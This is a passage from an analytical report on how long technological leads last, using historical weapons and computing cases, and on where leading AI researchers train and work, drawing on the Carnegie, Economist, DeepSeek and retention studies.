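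The Soviet bomb is a harder test of this view. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Soviet intelligence collected far more than Fuchs supplied. A Soviet physicist who joined the atomic espionage department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb.

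Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided that copying the American bomb was safer than relying on his own group's design. Although Stalin gave the work top priority, it took four years, slightly longer than the American project. By Khariton's account, the team had to repeat all of the American calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people for his laboratory, someone asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

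The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* argues instead that espionage made the Soviet bomb project much faster and much cheaper. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the stolen papers showed which routes worked. The Soviet team could therefore concentrate on one material and one design, whereas the Americans had paid for several at once. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. If he is right, the theft saved two or three years, but the project still took four years of work that no document could replace.

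Acquiring tacit knowledge was only part of that work, though, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken, since almost every nuclear programme had to make its own fissile material.

Later programmes leave the same doubt. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took five years to reach its first test, France took five and China about nine. All three first tests seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the skill were very hard to re-create. Pakistan reportedly received a detailed Chinese design and still took several years to master implosion, the inward explosion that sets off the bomb. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but still had no practical design by 1991. Its main weakness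 was a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its best hope of obtaining plutonium.

The American lead was much shorter for the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi date the American test to 1952 and the Soviet test to 1953. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that tacit knowledge matters most for the first bomb. Another possible lesson is that by 1949 the Soviet Union had both a copied bomb and an organisation that had solved the problems for itself and could move on to the next weapon.

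### Battleships and stealth fighters

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this advantage has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. One of the two challengers they compare is Germany, which set out to match HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship completed in 1906 that made older ones obsolete. Britain's lead rested on a design that other industrial countries could study and on shipbuilding skills that they largely shared. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years after Britain.

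The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's answer, the J-20, in 2017. China had a far larger economy relative to its rival than most earlier challengers, and American officials believed that its hackers had taken large amounts of design data. Gilli and Gilli attribute the delay to the number of small things that can go wrong in a modern aircraft. They point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with a single engine. A modern fighter also runs on several million lines of software, and at the error rate they cite in War on the Rocks, 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, each million lines would contain 5,900 defects. Stolen drawings do not show how the original engineers found and fixed such faults.

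*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that Gilli and Gilli give little attention to export controls and intellectual property law, which also keep China from parts of the industrial base it would need. Imperial Germany faced nothing comparable, so some of the difference between three years and twelve may be due to law rather than complexity.

Events since 2019 have weakened the case further without overturning it. Gilli and Gilli named engines as one of China's worst problems, and early J-20s flew with Russian ones. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military, the J-20 and the older J-10 had switched to Chinese WS-10 engines by the end of 2021. By 2023 Chinese engineers were reportedly testing the more powerful WS-15 on the J-20. China displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and a month later onlookers filmed two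 new tailless combat aircraft flying. China has plainly become a serious producer, but outsiders cannot check how reliable the engines are or how well the aircraft would fight, so it is hard to say whether it has caught up. Work on the WS-10 began in the 1980s, so even a rich and determined follower needed more than thirty years to stop depending on Russian engines for its best fighters.

### Weather forecasting by computer

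The early contest to forecast the weather by computer is a closer match to AI, because it depended on calculation and a small pool of experts. American researchers led at first. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first computer forecasts based on the equations of physics. The computer they used, the ENIAC, took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast. Their method was public, but a lack of fast computers and of people who knew how to forecast with them held other countries back.

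*The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) follows five countries from this result to routine forecasting. Sweden was the first to forecast routinely, in 1954. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish meteorologist who had held leading posts in the United States, returned home after the war and brought in former colleagues as visitors. The Swedish government wanted to buy American computers, but in 1948 the State Department signalled tight export controls, so Sweden built its own, called BESK. It owed much to von Neumann's design and was briefly the fastest computer in the world. Rossby then persuaded the Swedish air force to pay for daily forecasts. The export controls had helped to create a foreign competitor to American computer makers. When the United States relaxed them in the 1960s, competition from IBM crushed Sweden's computer industry.

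The United States followed in 1955, when it began routine weather forecasts by computer. Japan had the talent early. Shigekata Syono's group in Tokyo began publishing on the method in 1950, and one of his students spent two years at Princeton with Charney's team. But the Japanese weather service did not get its own computer until 1959, the year it began routine computer forecasts. By the early 1960s almost a dozen of Syono's students had emigrated to American universities.

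Britain had experts and wartime experience with computers, but it came last of the five, in 1965. Its weather service borrowed other people's computers until 1959, when it acquired one that did about 300 calculations a second. The IBM computer that Japan bought that year did 12,000. The service's research director had also chosen a more demanding type of model than Charney's. John Mason, a new head of the service, forced the change within a month of taking over, although staff wanted another six to twelve months.

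Yang finds a strong correlation between the year a country got its first weather computer and the year it began routine forecasts. But the sample is only five countries, and a weather service tends to buy a computer once it has decided to forecast with one, so the dates might match even if the decision mattered more than the machine. Japan's nine-year wait is better evidence that the machine mattered, because its researchers knew what to do but could not do it without the hardware. The early American lead did not last. Yang writes that American weather models now perform less well than European and British ones, and that Europe's forecasting centre has almost four times the computing power of its American counterpart.

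### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as these contests suggest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gained economic leadership in past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machinery, electricity and computers, more widely than their rivals did. The more familiar explanation is that a country leads by inventing something, dominating the new industry while it is young and earning monopoly profits. Ding thinks the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to do so.

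Ding's cases separate the two explanations because the country that led in invention often did not become the leading economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and much of advanced chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected their country to lose its economic leadership. The United States kept its lead, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. In each case, he credits a broad supply of ordinary engineers, and the schools that trained them, more than a few brilliant inventors.

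If AI follows this pattern, governments would do better to train engineers who can fit AI into hospitals, factories and offices than to compete for a few hundred elite researchers.

The main reply is that AGI would speed up invention itself. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could use it to produce new varieties for one region after another. An AI that does research would be a far more general method of inventing. Its owner could benefit from using it in a single laboratory, long before it spread. It might also do some of the work of the ordinary engineers in Ding's account, and so spread faster than earlier technologies, which took decades. Electric motors, for example, did not supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920, almost forty years after the first power stations opened.

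Earlier general-purpose technologies also improved the means of invention, however. Machine tools were used to make better machine tools, and engineers designed new computers on old ones, but neither technology gave the country that invented it a runaway lead. People still had to do much of the work in each round, and they were slow. The reply therefore depends on AI removing people from nearly all of the research process, and on returns to research staying high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Unless both conditions hold, Ding's history is a better guide than the scenarios of a sudden win. If they do hold, three industrial revolutions run by human engineers are little guide to the outcome inside the laboratory, though they may still help us estimate how long its inventions take to reach an army or an economy.

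### How far the cases apply to AI

AI should be easier to copy than a bomb or a fighter in one important way. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately on suitable chips. Fuchs, by contrast, handed over only a description of a bomb, and Pakistan needed years to turn a design into a working weapon.

Stolen code can also contain knowledge that its owners do not know they have. The rebuilt lasers failed because nobody had written down which details mattered, but a full copy of a laboratory's training code includes all its settings, including any that matter for reasons nobody understands. The copy is less useful to someone with different chips, who must change parts of the software without knowing which changes are safe.

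Aschenbrenner's belief that a rival could learn the algorithmic recipe in an hour's call may not conflict with Collins, since the laser builders also learned by telephone. Their calls helped when one person had built the laser and the other was trying to build it. An hour's call may likewise be enough between two teams that both train large models, but nearly useless to a country that has no such team.

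A country that copies an AI model does not learn from it how to build the next one, and this matters more for AI than for weapons. A bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki would still destroy a city today, but a language model loses most of its competitive value within a year or two. A country that relies on theft therefore has to keep stealing, while one that has built its own models can keep up when the theft stops. The Soviet Union, which repeated the American work for itself, was only a year behind on the hydrogen bomb. By this reasoning, skilled teams protect a country from falling behind for longer than stolen files do.

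But that reasoning weakens as AI gets better at AI research. A model that can do a researcher's work has some of the skill needed to make its successor, so whoever steals it gains research labor as well as a product. None of the historical cases has an equivalent, since a bomb can't help design other bombs in this way. If the model had learned from its developer's internal code and experiments, it might even pass on things that the developer's staff would otherwise have taught only in person. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model for research, much as Syono's group in Tokyo needed a computer.

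Trial and error is also faster in AI than in weapons design. Weapons designers could test a complete bomb only rarely, at great expense, and their instruments did not survive the explosion. AI developers can run thousands of small experiments and inspect the results, so a follower can relearn much on its own. Only the largest training runs resemble a nuclear test, because a team gets few attempts and mistakes are expensive. Companies can also sell useful models with known faults, whereas an air force cannot fly an engine that fails once in a thousand flights. The extreme complexity that slowed China's development of fighter jets is therefore a weaker barrier in AI, except where armies or hospitals require the same reliability.

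The table compares the leads in years. Researchers chose most of these technologies because they were hard to copy, so the lags are probably longer than average. Even so, a lack of know-how seldom seems to have delayed a capable, determined follower by more than a few years unless it also lacked materials, machines or access to suppliers. But a few years would be a very long time in AI if research accelerated as AI developers expect.

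| Technology | Who led | What held the lead | How the knowledge travelled | How long the lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | A Canadian defence laboratory | Two years of secrecy, then tacit skill | Visits, calls and long stays at laboratories with a working laser | Six months or less over the nearest rivals on the second version |
| Atomic bomb | United States | Fissile material, engineering skill and secrecy | Espionage, followed by a large Soviet effort to repeat the work | Four years over the Soviet Union, and one year for the hydrogen bomb |
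| Dreadnought battleship | Britain | A new design | Imitation by a country with similar industry | About three years over Germany |
| Stealth fighter | United States | Complexity, engines, software and export controls | Probably espionage, with long development in China | About twelve years to the J-20, and longer for its engines |
| Weather forecasting by computer | United States in research, Sweden in daily use | Fast computers and a few experts | Open publication, visits and migration | Sweden led the United States by one year, which led Japan by four and Britain by ten |

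## Where AI researchers train and work

The followers in those case histories often had the documents but lacked experienced people. The third step of the argument is that experienced people in AI work in a few countries and will stay there. Counts of researchers from different years show that where they work can change quickly.

The most recent large count is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in September 2026. They found that China had overtaken the United States as the place where most leading AI researchers work, but that the United States still gains far more researchers from abroad than any other country does. The makeup of the sample helps explain how both can be true.

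### How Carnegie counted

Ma and Yang started from the author lists of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the most selective in machine learning. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace the careers of 10,280 of them, or 40%. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, these are the authors for whom Ma and Yang could find both an undergraduate and a graduate history. The sample is large but not random, because it includes only people whose careers they could trace.

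In this count, a researcher's origin is the country of their first degree. Anyone with a first degree from China is Chinese-origin, whatever their passport, and a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American. The rule comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that made the 2019 and 2022 counts and closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* also treats Hong Kong as part of China and lists doctoral students under their universities, so "working in" a country can mean studying there. Ma and Yang looked up workplaces in the year after the conference, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* explains, so the 2025 workplace figures describe 2026.

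In the sample, 4,174 researchers (41%) worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 3,514 (34%) worked in the United States, down from 46%. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more exact figures for the three-year change, with China gaining 13.5 percentage points and the United States losing 12.2. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 46% to 57%, while the share with one from the United States fell from 20% to 13%.

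A country's share of authors could fall even as its number of authors grew, because the conference nearly tripled in size. Ma and Yang tracked 3,153 of the 9,617 authors at the 2022 conference. The table below scales their samples up to the whole conference. If the samples are representative, the number of authors working in the United States roughly doubled, while the number in China quadrupled.

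| Estimated number of authors | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conference (actual number) | 9,617 | 25,677 | 2.7 times |
| Working in China | 2,600 | 10,400 | 4.0 times |
| Working in the United States | 4,500 | 8,800 | 2.0 times |
| Chinese first degree, working in China | 2,500 | 10,100 | 4.0 times |
| Chinese first degree, working in the United States | 1,400 | 3,100 | 2.2 times |
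| American first degree, working in the United States | 1,700 | 3,000 | 1.8 times |

Nearly all of China's growth came from people who took their first degree in China and now work there, so it did not overtake the United States mainly by drawing researchers away from American laboratories.

### A third of the American pool began in China

Segye Ilbo reports that 21.2% of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample work in the United States, which is about 1,250 people, or 36% of the 3,514 researchers there. Of the 1,369 researchers with American first degrees, 155 work abroad, and the other 1,214 make up 35% of the American pool. The United States therefore relies on Chinese graduates about as much as on its own for its research at this conference. China does not rely on foreign graduates in this way, since 97% of the researchers working there also took their first degree there, according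 to Hindustan Times.

China is both the largest workplace for AI researchers and the largest exporter of them because it trains many more of them than the United States but keeps a smaller share. Of its graduates, 69% now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. The equivalent American rate is 89%.

The American rate, however, covers only people with American first degrees, who are about a third of the researchers in the country. It doesn't measure how many foreigners stay, which probably matters more for American AI.

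The Carnegie Endowment study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China "in 2025". That wording is misleading, because the figures only compare where people took their first degrees with where they work now, and some of them may have moved a decade ago. The American figure is the 2,300 people with foreign first degrees who work in the United States, minus the 155 with American first degrees who work elsewhere. The Chinese figure, calculated the same way, is 118 arrivals minus 1,847 departures. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate in California and then went home is counted the same as someone who never left.

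The same problem affects the study's most quotable number, a ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to every American-origin researcher in China. This does not mean that 30 Chinese researchers leave for every one who returns, because the ratio leaves out those who return. With about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, there must be about 42 American-origin researchers in China.

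In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, but that year's sample must have included only about ten American-origin researchers working in China. About five more would have brought the ratio down to its present level, so the change since then is weak evidence of a trend. The ratio is also high partly because China supplies more than four times as many researchers as the United States. It would exceed 4 to 1 even if both groups were equally willing to move. Chinese-origin researchers are about seven times as likely to work in the United States as American-origin researchers are to work in China.

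### Checking the count against others

The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026) draws on a separate analysis of the same conference. Its journalists randomly sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of the article. Among the authors at American institutions, about 35% had a first degree from China, and the same share had one from the United States. These shares are almost exactly those implied by the Carnegie figures.

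The two analyses differ more on China itself. The Economist found that 51% of all authors had a Chinese first degree, as VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports, and that about 37% work in China, as City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports. Carnegie's figures are 57% and 41%. Ma and Yang have the larger sample, but The Economist chose papers at random, which avoids one source of bias, so its lower figures deserve at least equal weight.

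The figures for 2022 differ too. MacroPolo's original count for that year covered 867 authors and put 42% of them in the United States and 28% in China, against 46% and 27% in Carnegie's larger sample. These differences are within MacroPolo's margin of error of seven points, but the choice of 2022 figures affects one of Carnegie's conclusions. Ma and Yang report that the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States rose by four points after 2022 (their data imply a rise from 32% to 36%), and they take this as a sign that the country still attracts talent. However, KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a MacroPolo figure of 38% for 2022, which would mean the share fell slightly. The safest conclusion is that the share was about a third in both years, with no clear trend.

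The share of AI researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to about 27% in 2022 and around 40% in 2025. Errors of a few percentage points in these figures would not change the upward trend.

The Economist projects that China could have twice as many of these researchers as the United States by 2028. The Carnegie figures would lead to a similar projection if the changes of the last three years were repeated. But part of the recent growth came from a rising retention rate, which cannot go above 100%. If China's share of first degrees stopped growing, the projection would come true only if about three-quarters of the Chinese-origin researchers now in the United States were in China instead. The forecast depends heavily on Chinese universities continuing to increase their share of the world's graduates. They may well do so, since nine of the ten universities that supplied the most authors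 in 2025 are Chinese, and about two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly twice the American proportion.

### Inside the American laboratories

Staff lists, where they exist, show who builds frontier models more directly than conference authorship does. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited with contributing to GPT-5, and 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, according to La Nación. When Meta set up its "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, a leaked list indicated that half of its researchers came from China.

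The 15% is well below the 35% for conference authors at American institutions, even though it counts people with any Chinese degree, not just a first degree. One reason may be that the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and management staff. If half of the 483 people listed were researchers, and everyone with a Chinese degree was among them, the share of researchers would be 30%. Meta's list is closer to a list of researchers alone, but it covers only a few months of hiring at one company. Together, the lists suggest that Chinese graduates are important at the frontier, but they don't establish the share to within about a factor of two.

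Foreign researchers usually enter American AI through the country's graduate schools. The *AI Talent Report*, by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, classified 154 fields of study as relevant to AI. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59% of the doctorates in those fields but only 11% of the bachelor's degrees. Their share of doctorates in other subjects was around 20%. Between 2015 and 2022, advertisements for AI software jobs grew by nearly 32% a year, while the number of relevant doctorates grew by about 3%. The fields are broad, and many of these graduates will never work on AI, but the doctoral programs clearly rely on foreign students.

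An advantage that depends on foreign students is easier to lose than one that depends on a country's own schools. But it is also harder for a rival to copy quickly, since China has drawn very few people whose first degree is from another country. A comparison of totals doesn't show that the US advantage depends on foreign students while China's depends on its own schools.

### Keeping people and attracting new ones

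Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked individual researchers from MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

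Those six years included visa delays, the pandemic, and a series of espionage cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Given these obstacles, 87 is a high number. It is close to the historical rate of about 90% for long-term stays among Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate. With a sample of 100, the true figure is probably between 79% and 92%.

Forty-one of the 87 worked for American companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Another 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Three had founded companies.

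The ten who left were prominent. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large Chinese technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to start Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. He counts the same as any other author in a retention rate. If frontier work depends on a few exceptional people, as ARI argues, a country could keep 87% of its foreign researchers and still lose some of those who matter most.

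The United States has been less successful at attracting new researchers than at keeping those it has. In 2019, 56% of the Chinese-origin authors at the conference worked or studied in the United States. Carnegie's figures are 32% for 2022 and 21% for 2025. The share fell even though few people left, because most of the authors were new and many of the new Chinese authors never went to the United States. The conference grew by about 16,000 authors between 2022 and 2025, so at least 62% of the 2025 authors had not been at the 2022 conference.

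Carnegie attributes this to a booming industry at home and American visa restrictions. Ma also told an interviewer that Chinese salaries are now fairly close to those in Silicon Valley, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The count cannot separate these causes, because it does not distinguish people who would have stayed anyway from those who could not get a visa.

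The Economist's analysis found, by VnEconomy's account, that the share of Chinese researchers who came back from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This need not contradict the follow-up study, because the two looked at different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were already at American institutions in 2019, while The Economist looked at recent authors, including people who went home soon after their studies. Younger researchers may be more willing to return than the established ones were. Following up the 2025 authors would settle this, but it will take some years.

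How much the loss of newcomers matters depends on when AGI arrives. If Chinese-origin researchers kept leaving the United States at the rate of those six years, a little over 2% a year, half of them would be gone in about 30 years (ignoring retirement). A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031. If AGI arrives before then, the researchers the United States already has will matter more than those it fails to attract, but if it takes decades, the newcomers will matter more. A fall in arrivals could have an effect sooner than the length of a doctorate suggests, because frontier laboratories sometimes hire people before they finish their training. OpenAI, for example, has hired researchers straight from high school.

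### The authors at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese laboratory that built competitive models largely with people trained in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the researchers credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, 197 had belonged to a Chinese institution at some point, including 111 who had never belonged to one elsewhere. Forty-nine had belonged to an American institution at some point, most of them for just a year.

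Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, after DeepSeek had published two more papers. The number of authors had grown from 223 to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The number with some American affiliation had risen to 80. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore wrongly describes DeepSeek's team as educated entirely in China.

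DeepSeek's core group looks less home-grown than the rest of the company. Of the 31 people who are authors on all seven papers, only ten have a purely Chinese record. The 80 people with American experience are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. DeepSeek's example shows that a Chinese company can recruit most of its staff at home, but it leaves open whether one could have done as well with nobody who had worked abroad.

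The Hoover study's conclusion about American retention is weaker. Johnston and Zegart found that 70% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States went back. They conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But everyone in the study had worked on a DeepSeek paper, so a Chinese student who finished a doctorate at Stanford and joined Google would not be in it. A sample drawn from a Chinese company's staff will always include a high proportion of returnees. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by choosing their 100 people before anyone knew who would leave, so theirs is the better estimate of American retention.

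The data also contain errors, so the finding that about half the DeepSeek authors had purely Chinese careers is approximate. OpenAlex lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' American institutions in 2025. A few AI researchers may work there, but it seems likelier that OpenAlex sometimes confused people with the same name. Such errors would credit the authors with other people's foreign affiliations and citations, making the team look more international and more eminent than it is. Missing records would make the team look less international, because a student who spent two years abroad without publishing would appear never to have left.

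Zegart and Johnston also used citations to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press accounts had suggested. They compared the researchers with the 265 people credited in a document on OpenAI's o1 model. The 31 core DeepSeek authors had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the OpenAI group. But this compares only DeepSeek's core authors with OpenAI's full list. For all the DeepSeek authors, the median was 249, lower than OpenAI's. Their average was also lower, at about 1,000 against 4,403, because OpenAI's list included a few extremely well-known people. Some of the DeepSeek authors were not researchers. The author list for its V3 model includes 30 people who labelled data and 17 from business and compliance. By 2026 the median for the larger DeepSeek group had risen to 681, in part because many people had cited DeepSeek's own papers.

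### South Korea, Singapore, Europe and India

About three-quarters of the researchers in Carnegie's sample work in China or the United States. The rest of the world has become more dependent on one or the other, but not uniformly.

South Korea's position resembles China's on a smaller scale. It had 487 researchers in the sample, 4.7% of the total, and kept 77% of its own graduates, the second-highest rate after the United States. Its leading technical university, KAIST, rose from 15th to third in Carnegie's ranking of institutions. South Korea has built this workforce with almost no immigration. Nearly 590 people, 5.7% of the sample, earned their first degrees there. If the country kept 77% of them, only about 35 of the researchers working there had a first degree from elsewhere.

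Singapore had 271 researchers, not far behind the United Kingdom's 312, although the United Kingdom has more than ten times as many people. Both of Singapore's main universities moved into the top twenty. A small country can evidently become a centre of AI research within a few years, which is encouraging for possible partners in a coalition. It may still be unable to train a frontier model, because that also takes more chips than most countries can afford.

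Europe is harder to judge, but the case for its decline is not very strong, at least in the Carnegie Endowment study's data. The study describes Europe as faltering because its share of first degrees fell from 7.2% to 6.4% and both ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the ranking of top institutions. However, Europe kept 60% of its graduates. It also hosted 706 researchers, not counting those in the United Kingdom, and supplied only about 660, so on Carnegie's own measure it gained slightly more people than it lost. Ma and Yang also acknowledge that their sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry, and that this affects the direction of the European trend, though not the American or Chinese ones.

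Only 10% of the 411 researchers with an Indian first degree work in India, the lowest rate of the 11 countries and regions in the study. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the rate at one-fifth in 2022 and took this as a sign that India was getting better at keeping people. But MacroPolo's sample probably included only about fifty Indian graduates, so both the earlier improvement and the decline since may have been chance. Both counts still show that most researchers with an Indian first degree work abroad. India's share of first degrees fell from 6.2% to 4%, but only because other countries' numbers grew faster. Scaled up to the whole conference, the number of Indian-origin authors rose by about 70%.

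Even before the latest count, leading researchers were becoming less likely to work abroad. MacroPolo found that 42% did in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. If this trend has continued, each country's share of researchers will depend more on whom it educates and less on whom it can attract. That would favour China and make any country's lead in talent somewhat more durable.

### What a conference paper measures

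These counts all use published research as a stand-in for the ability to build frontier models, and the two may not match well. A researcher can write an excellent NeurIPS paper on compressing models or on the mathematics of learning with a few chips and no experience of a large training run. A much smaller group has the tacit knowledge that matters most for the argument, such as how to rescue a failing run, and nobody has published a count of these people.

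Many of them have also stopped publishing. In 2022 Google was first in the ranking of institutions, and Microsoft and Meta were in the top ten. By 2025 Google had fallen to seventh, behind six universities, and Microsoft and Meta had dropped out of the top ten. It is much more likely that American companies became more secretive and universities grew, particularly in China, than that these companies lost their researchers in three years. A company that keeps its best work private falls in the ranking even though its know-how may be growing. Chinese developers have tended to publish more about their models, so the ranking is probably biased in China's favour.

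The conference has also become less exclusive. It accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. The acceptance rate stayed at roughly a quarter, but with so many more submissions, the accepted authors are not necessarily as elite a group. Ma and Yang compare them to Navy Seals, which is generous for a group of more than 25,000 people. The field has grown too, so the conference may still admit a similar fraction of it. But an argument about a few exceptional teams would be better supported by data on a smaller group.

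In addition to its general sample, MacroPolo looked at everyone who wrote a paper chosen for oral presentation at the 2022 conference, 955 people whom it regarded as roughly the top 2% of the field. Far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country, and the US lead was wider than among authors in general. Carnegie's key findings for 2025 do not report on this group separately, so China could have overtaken the United States among authors as a whole while still trailing among the very best, or it could be ahead in both.

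Head counts also don't show which subjects researchers work on. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted nearly 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and compared each country's share of work on a topic with the world average. Chinese researchers specialised in computer vision and older statistical methods, while American researchers specialised in language and robotics, among other topics. Countries also tended to move into topics close to those they already worked on, because the same people could do both. Language was the more useful speciality when chatbots arrived, which was after the period the data cover. Chinese companies have since built strong language models, so China's early specialisation was evidently not a lasting barrier.

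Even the figures for cities and institutions depend on the method. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper that the 2025 conference accepted, rather than a sample, and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main centres. Their project, AI World, ranked Tsinghua University first among institutions, whereas Carnegie ranked Peking University first and Tsinghua second. Both methods show AI research concentrated in two countries and a handful of cities, but a government that wanted to restrict or recruit particular groups would need more exact figures.

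The next edition may not be comparable. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS said they would refuse papers from institutions under American sanctions, which would have excluded Huawei and other Chinese companies. They withdrew the rule four days later and apologised. By then, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott and cancelled funding for scientists who wanted to attend. If many Chinese researchers stay away, China's share of authors will fall in 2026 even if no researchers have changed jobs.

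## What happens when scientists move or are kept out

The counts of AI researchers cannot separate the effect of American visa rules from that of better prospects in China. They also cannot show how much researchers contribute to a country's strength in AI, because a country that is already strong may attract more of them. Finer measures leave cause and effect unclear too. Scientists who cite the best recent research write more highly cited papers, but VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their work, points out that this may only mean that productive people cite one another, as the physicists behind quantum theory did.

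Natural experiments avoid this problem because the event that moves scientists, or cuts them off, has nothing to do with how well their research was going. Economists compare the people or fields affected by the event with similar ones that were not. If output falls by ten papers in the affected group and rises by two in the comparison group, the estimated effect is a loss of twelve. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. It assumes that output in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event, so careful researchers check whether it did so beforehand.

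### What Germany lost

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, depending on whom they happened to employ. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the two events to compare the value of people with the value of buildings and equipment.

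A department that lost 10% of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run. A standard deviation measures how widely departments normally differ. Waldinger could still detect the drop in output in 1980. A department that lost 10% of its physical capital produced only 0.05 standard deviations less research, and that drop did not last.

Waldinger's other studies of the dismissals, summarised in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013), help to explain the difference. Doctoral students did worse after their university lost eminent scientists. Professors who stayed published as much as before, but their departments declined because the people they hired later were less good. The departments had lost much of their ability to attract and train successors, as well as the work of those who left.

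Losing a leading researcher probably harms the rest of an AI laboratory more than that last result suggests. Most professors in a 1930s department worked on separate problems, whereas the staff of an AI laboratory work together on one model, more like co-authors. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found in 2010 that the co-authors of star scientists published less after the star died. The result for the 1930s departments is therefore probably weak evidence against the idea that a laboratory's know-how lies in the team.

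The comparison with buildings may not apply to AI, because AI chips are more like specialised laboratory equipment than lecture halls. Scientists in the 1930s needed little expensive equipment, and a bombed university could rebuild. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods in modern laboratories, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output.

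### What the United States gained

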